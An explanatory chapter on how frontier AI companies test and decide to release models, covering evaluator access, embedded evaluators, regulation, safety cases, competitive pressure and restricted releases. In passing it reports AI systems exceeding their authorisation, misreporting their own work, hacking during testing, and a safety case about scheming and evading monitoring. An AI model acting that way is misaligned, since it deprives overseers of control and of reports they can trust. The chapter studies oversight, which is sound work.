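The GPT-4o episode had made OpenAI realise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Before GPT-5's release, Microsoft's testers found that the model had room to improve in how it responded to some people in mental or emotional distress, which matched OpenAI's own findings about earlier models. OpenAI then worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad responses, and retrained the fast model.

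OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15%, including some of the same users, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people.

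OpenAI built new tests for mental health, covering delusions, psychosis and mania, and for emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. When it later ran them on the August version, 27.3% of answers were acceptable on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance. For the October version, the figures were 92.6% and 97.6%.

The increases overstate the change typical users would see, because OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly. It estimated that inadequate responses in real traffic fell by 65% for mental health and 80% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers for mental health and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. They agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so some clinicians would dislike particular answers even if a model scored perfectly on OpenAI's definitions.

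GPT-5's reasoning model scored only 46.6% on mental health in the new tests, although it resisted jailbreaks very well.

Since GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI has tested for harm that builds up over a long conversation by having another model play the user throughout. OpenAI now grades every reply. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on all of these tests.

Outside groups have tested similar harms with less favourable results. Campaigners gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts on topics such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and GPT-4o gave 52 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). If the two sets of answers were independent samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. It is more troubling that about half of GPT-5's answers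 were harmful, though that result depends on the campaigners' choice of prompts and definition of harm.

### When a worse score should block release

OpenAI made the new tests part of its standard checks before release, and the fast version of GPT-5.1 soon scored worse on them than the October model. The score fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on mental health and from 98.6% to 94.5% on emotional reliance, so unacceptable answers roughly doubled on the first test and nearly quadrupled on the second. OpenAI released the model on 12 November 2025 and said it would keep investigating.

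A developer can't block every release that does worse on something. If 13 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm about half the time. The test itself may also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the hate-speech score falling from 94.3% to 86.8%, but OpenAI found that the grader had penalised translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. Comparisons across system cards are even less reliable. OpenAI scored GPT-5.1's reasoning model at 83.7% for non-violent illegal activity in the GPT-5.4 card and at 99.0% in the GPT-5.5 card seven weeks later.

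The sensible response to a worse score is therefore to run both models again on new conversations, have people read the failures, and estimate how often they would occur in real use. That estimate can be very different from the failure rate in testing. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the hard harassment prompts, but OpenAI estimated that only about 0.056% of its replies in ordinary traffic would break the harassment policy.

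If the decline is real and the harm is serious, the developer should usually delay the release. Users already have the previous model, which does better on that harm, so they lose little by waiting a few more weeks. The exception is when the new model is much safer in other ways, as GPT-5 was on sycophancy, because waiting would then prolong a different harm. Developers should set the largest decline they will accept in each category before they see the results, for the same reason that they set capability thresholds in advance.

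By this standard, OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.1 was defensible for mental health, because early measurements in live traffic pointed to a slight improvement. It was harder to defend for emotional reliance, where the live measurements also suggested that performance had declined. Those measurements were too imprecise to be conclusive, but six months earlier OpenAI had promised to block launches even on inconclusive evidence of a problem.

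## Outside testers and legal duties

OpenAI wrote and ran the test on which GPT-5.1 did worse, and decided for itself whether the result should delay the release. External evaluators can find what a developer missed and give the public more reason to trust the results. How much they can do depends on what the developer gives them, because private evaluators have no legal right to see an unreleased model.

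### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs a version of the model close to the one customers will get, plus a helpful-only version for tests of dangerous capabilities. Both should stay available after the company has moved on to a newer model, so that someone can rerun a test that gave a surprising result.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). With white-box access, evaluators can examine all the model's activations and train it further.

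Deeper access can save a lot of testing. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, at least for a model that answers without reasoning first.

Evaluators also need to know how the developer trained the model and what the developer's own tests found, or they may miss the same problems the developer missed. METR had to accept some of OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5's training without verifying them.

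Developers have good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities can work out details of its architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and logs of which files an evaluator opened.

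Evaluators need time to build tests for the new model, find the faults in those tests and run them again. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes a report can still decline to share its next model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers who rely on voluntary access have to stay on good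 terms with the companies.

### How much time evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that companies and evaluators have published, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. All but the last row below come from that list. The Astra figure is from OpenAI's system card. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training.

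| Model and release date | Evaluator | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Checkpoints, chain of thought, assurances about training | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | An early snapshot | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Pre-release checkpoint | 2 weeks |
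| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Pre-release model | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Pre-release model | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | A near-final version | 3 days |

METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 of the 20 working days the Code suggests, and miclchen found no documented period longer than this for any recent model. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the suggested time. METR had only a week with the earlier GPT-4.5, so access has not declined steadily, and GPT-5 looks more like an exception. Many companies publish no figures, and their evaluators may have had more or less time.

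Outside testers can run out of time before a model is released, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. That was more honest than giving a hurried verdict, but Anthropic still released the model without Apollo's assessment.

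In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached a cap on its use. A cap restricts testers more as tests get longer. Astra took 29 hours to carry out its first browser attack, so an evaluator who had three days and could run only one test at a time could complete only two such attempts.

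Testing has also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it could easily turn a test into another attack on people who had not agreed to one.

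Testers stand to gain from more access and money, so their complaints need some independent support. Published access times support their complaints about time, but the evidence on cost and usage caps comes mostly from the testers themselves.

### Embedded evaluators

More time with a finished model would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Outside testers can't check that coverage by sending the model prompts.

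Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already taken part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally, which METR ran for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's written argument about the risk from automated research. But these were separate exercises, and a company could change its practices between them.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both training and finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

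The companies then had to decide what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October, according to a Reuters report published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

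Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, if it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

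This comes close to what Amodei promised, but only for METR. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator raises a different problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture may do careful work, but it doesn't meet the standard evaluators had set out in a public letter, which argued that nobody should hold this role while doing other significant business with the company being evaluated.

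### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI has given evaluators less access. In its first pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study its monitoring system. The researchers saw internal code and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept their computers on the premises. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

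On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a larger programme:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with a further assessment of its monitors planned.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
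- Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choices but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling a later, weaker White House agreement.

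Apollo's terms narrow the promise, partly to protect trade secrets. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

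Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

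In June, the on-call staff let the hacking evaluation continue despite an alert. An evaluator who could read their messages might have challenged that decision the same day, while one assigned to a particular training run would probably never have heard about it.

Apollo did get one important right, which is to explain publicly what it could not check and how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Readers will at least be able to tell a clean result from an area nobody examined, which they could not always do with the summer pilot.

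### What the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks on them, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

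These duties began on 2 August 2025, five days before the release of GPT-5, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. It doesn't approve releases in advance, but it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model around the time of its release. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

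The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step-change. Without a rule like this, a company can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

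California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

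Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which aims to show the public what risks are emerging. He contrasts all three with the binding regulation he now wants, which would let the government stop a release.

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the institute's first results, which came from evaluating an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 and another with Opus 4.6. President Trump has since signed an executive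 order calling for voluntary government access to models before release, according to Quartz.

In late September 2026, Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page document doesn't specify how to carry it out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal penalty.

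| Rule or agreement | Who is covered | Who checks | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations offered in the EU | The Commission's AI Office | Not through prior approval, but the Commission can require restriction or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The state's attorney general, who can seek fines | No |
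| New York RAISE Act | Similar large developers | A new state office and the attorney general | No |
| CAISI agreements | Companies that agree to take part | CAISI | No |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Evaluators the company chooses | No |

California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is about half the cost of the trial with 153 novices, so a large developer could treat a fine as a minor expense. Lawsuits may worry companies more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. The suit came four months after that attack, so it could change only the company's later behaviour.

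Publication rules also work badly if companies write one document for the regulator and use another. OpenAI (2026) published a separate legal framework but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Mowshowitz took this as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real" if it has to. A company may have two documents in good faith because it wants to do more than the law demands, but regulators can most easily enforce the one written for them, which may be the weaker one.

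### Anthropic's proposal for a power to block

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require more than transparency. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory third-party testing in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations could run them if the government authorised and inspected those organisations.

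Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they would be much harder to ignore than California's. But the framework is milder than the essay on testing. Developers would test their own models and hire at least one independent evaluator to review the findings, according to Quartz. The evaluator could catch bad reasoning but would have trouble noticing that the developer had skipped a test.

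The June proposal concentrated on release. On 30 November, after a summer in which models caused harm during testing, Amodei extended it to the training and internal use of advanced models. Companies would have to assess the risks before either, give embedded evaluators employee-like access, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. He also wants Congress to make his recommended wait of 60 to 90 days compulsory.

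Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He wrote that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would override certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Evidence of such a harm is hard to get before release, so the government could rarely use this power.

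Other critics object to the power itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and keep competitors out. The June thresholds partly address this objection, since they would exempt most start-ups. But a challenger would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival. It would then need one of the few qualified evaluators, most of whom already know Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems. A publicly funded testing body that had to serve every developer on equal terms would reduce the incumbents' advantage.

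Le Pogam also called the regulator a single point of failure and complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the June essay, which limits the regulator's power to the four named risks and calls for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Still, the worry is reasonable, and Anthropic's own history supports it. Quartz reports that the government added the company to a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An official with a similar grievance could use a testing law to delay a release. Published reasons, fixed deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would make that harder, although judges would need access to much of the same secret evidence as the evaluators.

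Fist, Khan and colleagues share some of this caution in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They think any new policy should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Their recommendations include giving the government more information about automated AI research and improving its ability to understand that information. That seems a sensible first step even for someone who supports a power to block, because an agency that can't judge the evidence would have to rely on the companies it regulates.

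Congress has stronger bills before it. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers could not deploy a model without complying, and would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The government would then have deeper access than any evaluator in the table of access times had. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

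The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for AI legislation but did not make a strong law likely. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress might get that much support.

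## Making the release decision under commercial pressure

Until Congress passes a stronger law, each company decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The executives who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue, and they usually know that a rival is about to launch a similar model.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what a new model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. Its specialists know the evidence best, but they can only make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release.

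Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the release decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also received reports from staff who thought the company was breaking its own rules. The two had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Requiring the officer's approval is a check on the chief executive, but a weak one when the officer is a co-founder, as Jared Kaplan was. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has explained its reasoning in risk reports, which it publishes with redactions. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values these reports because they often reveal embarrassing or alarming things about the company, but he doubts anyone could write a legal requirement for them that a company couldn't game.

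Under Google DeepMind's framework, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils as examples of such a body, so outsiders can't tell from it who approved a particular model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents the company's evidence on its newest family, covering safeguards, capability assessments and outside testing.

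Employees can object internally and outside evaluators can object in public, but neither group can stop a release at any of the three companies.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case suits this kind of decision because it lays out the reasoning in a form that someone else can attack. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. DeepMind published one in 2025 about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could do severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Stripped down, it has three parts:

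- Claim: Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.
- Argument: To do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation, such as how people monitor it. A model that lacks either ability can't succeed.
- Evidence: The model's results on tests of stealth and situational awareness.

The argument makes DeepMind's job much easier because the company has to show only that one of the two abilities is missing. But a critic could challenge the assumption that severe harm requires much stealth. If it doesn't, good test results would no longer support the claim.

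Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two accidents in which ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading company Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident involved concealment, so a misaligned model with the same access might also be able to cause such harm without hiding anything.

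The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the minimum for severe harm. They had to choose a figure because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or how long the case would stay valid while DeepMind worked to improve some of the abilities it said the model lacked.

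Most importantly for a release decision, the reviewers couldn't tell from the safety case, DeepMind's framework or the model card whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5, or whether it was only a research exercise. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. But a safety case protects the public only if the release depends on it, and the company has never shown that this one did.

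Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. They argue that AI developers invite this by starting too late. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, whereas an AI developer tends to finish a model, test it and argue that the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks companies should concentrate on collecting evidence because setting out to argue for safety makes people reason worse about it.

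A company can reduce both problems by writing on the first page, before testing starts, which decision the document is for, who will make it, and what result would lead to a refusal. It can then ask someone with no stake in the launch to write the opposing case.

### How pressure reaches the testers

A fixed launch date is the most direct form of pressure. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's newest models had only days, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to automated tests.

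Automation plausibly explains part of the change, since a developer can rerun an old set of questions overnight. It doesn't help with laboratory trials, long hacking operations or failures that nobody has thought to test for, and these have become more important as models have improved.

Rivals' launches add to the pressure. In December 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11. A company under that kind of pressure is unlikely to welcome a request for three more weeks of testing, though the dates alone don't prove that OpenAI skipped any tests.

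The same newsletter mainly covered a release by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the weights of a model it claimed was close to the best American ones. The model's system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests, though DeepSeek may have run some without publishing them. Transformer thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but worried that the release would help American companies justify racing. A company can argue that releasing a dangerous model does little harm if others will exist anyway.

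### Clauses about what rivals do

All three leading companies have written a version of that question into their safety frameworks. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

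Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in February 2025, when it described its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections.

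The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This is a good argument about misuse if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. It fails for loss of control, because each additional model adds to the danger. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. A rival's carelessness would then be a reason for more caution. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could cover this, but a clause that applied only to misuse would be clearer.

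Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its promise to pause on its own if it could not put adequate protections in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a news summary, the new policy in effect lets Anthropic release a model it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman told Time that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. She denied that the change was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

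These reasons have some force. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses revenue and influence it could have used to promote better rules. But the original promise was useful because it applied when stopping would hurt the company, and the condition about a lead removes most of that value. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a lead that everyone agrees is significant.

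In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the looser promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi points out that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. The 2023 pledge depended on whether the required protections were in place, which people could argue about, whereas others can't easily observe a change in the chief executive's beliefs.

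Competition can also encourage caution. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, rivals become much more interested in that practice. thezvi likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a practice because they want the job. He also thinks Anthropic speeds up the whole race by competing at the front, which does more harm than good if even the best current practice falls well short of what safety requires.

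### What a six-week delay costs

A simple calculation shows why a company and the public can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to wait. All the figures are assumptions:

- A firm earns $65 billion a year.
- Its new model would add 10% to that revenue.
- A six-week delay loses those sales for good.
- The model might cause a disaster costing $100 billion.
- The firm would bear 5% of that cost, through lawsuits and lost business.

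The new model would bring in $6.5 billion a year. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so the delay costs about $0.75 billion. It is worthwhile if it prevents at least that much expected harm:

required cut in probability = cost of delay ÷ harm to whoever is deciding

Suppose a six-week delay costs $0.75 billion and a disaster would do $100 billion of harm. For society, the delay breaks even if it cuts the chance of disaster by 0.75 percentage points (0.75 ÷ 100). The firm would lose only $5 billion in a disaster, so it would need a cut of 15 points (0.75 ÷ 5). If six weeks of work would lower the chance from 2% to 1%, the public should want the delay, but a firm that cared only about money should refuse it. The firm would have to bear 75% of the harm before a one-point cut repaid the cost.

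Competition widens the gap between the firm's figure and society's. If a rival launches during those six weeks and takes half of the new business for the following year, the firm loses another $3.25 billion. Its total loss is then $4 billion, and it would need a cut of 80 points. Society's figure hardly changes, because customers who switch to the rival still get a model.

The rival also makes the delay less effective. If half of the harm the six weeks would have prevented happens through the rival's model, the real cut falls from one point to half a point, and the delay is no longer worthwhile even for society. If both firms wait, neither loses customers to the other, and an attacker can't turn to the rival's new model. This is the best argument for a legal waiting period, and it explains how an executive can sincerely ask for a rule he wouldn't follow alone.

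The 5% may be too low for a very valuable company. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News. A disaster that reduced its value by 10% would cost shareholders $130 billion, so a delay would be worth it to them if it lowered the probability of disaster by about 0.6 percentage points. But the potential loss will motivate a delay only if people can trace the harm to the company and executives take that possibility seriously beforehand.

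Lost sales are only part of the cost of a delay. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during its summer pauses, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. However, some customers will still buy the model after a six-week delay, so the delay costs less than the example suggests.

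### Restricting, suspending and withholding finished models

Companies made at least seven decisions of this kind between April and November 2026.

| Model | Main concern | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Restricted to trusted organisations | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that would expose its hacking ability | Released on 9 June, suspended on 12 June under government pressure | Sales and service during the suspension |
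| GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability | Delayed, then released with limits on security work | About four weeks; interruptions to legitimate work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authorisation; poor reporting of its own work | Withheld | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Misuse by hackers | Released first to vetted security experts | No published estimate |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | General release on hold | "Costly delays", with no figure |
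| Anthropic's next base model | Theft of its weights; alignment | Start of training moved from November to January | At least six weeks of large-scale training |

Restricting a model is often the cheapest choice, since the company can still sell to approved customers and learn from them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but kept it from the public partly because it was extremely good at getting past cyber defences. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this but adds that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement. A restriction therefore depends on the security of every approved customer, which a company needs to check as carefully as the model.

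Google did something similar with Argon on 30 September. It voluntarily gave the American government early access and planned to collect testers' feedback before releasing the model widely, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Early testers used Argon to find a flaw that other advanced models had missed and that exposed sensitive personal information in hospital software, which shows the benefit of letting defenders go first. The caution doesn't seem to have slowed Google for long. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its approach, came out on 13 October, and Freedom Bunker reports that the company rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

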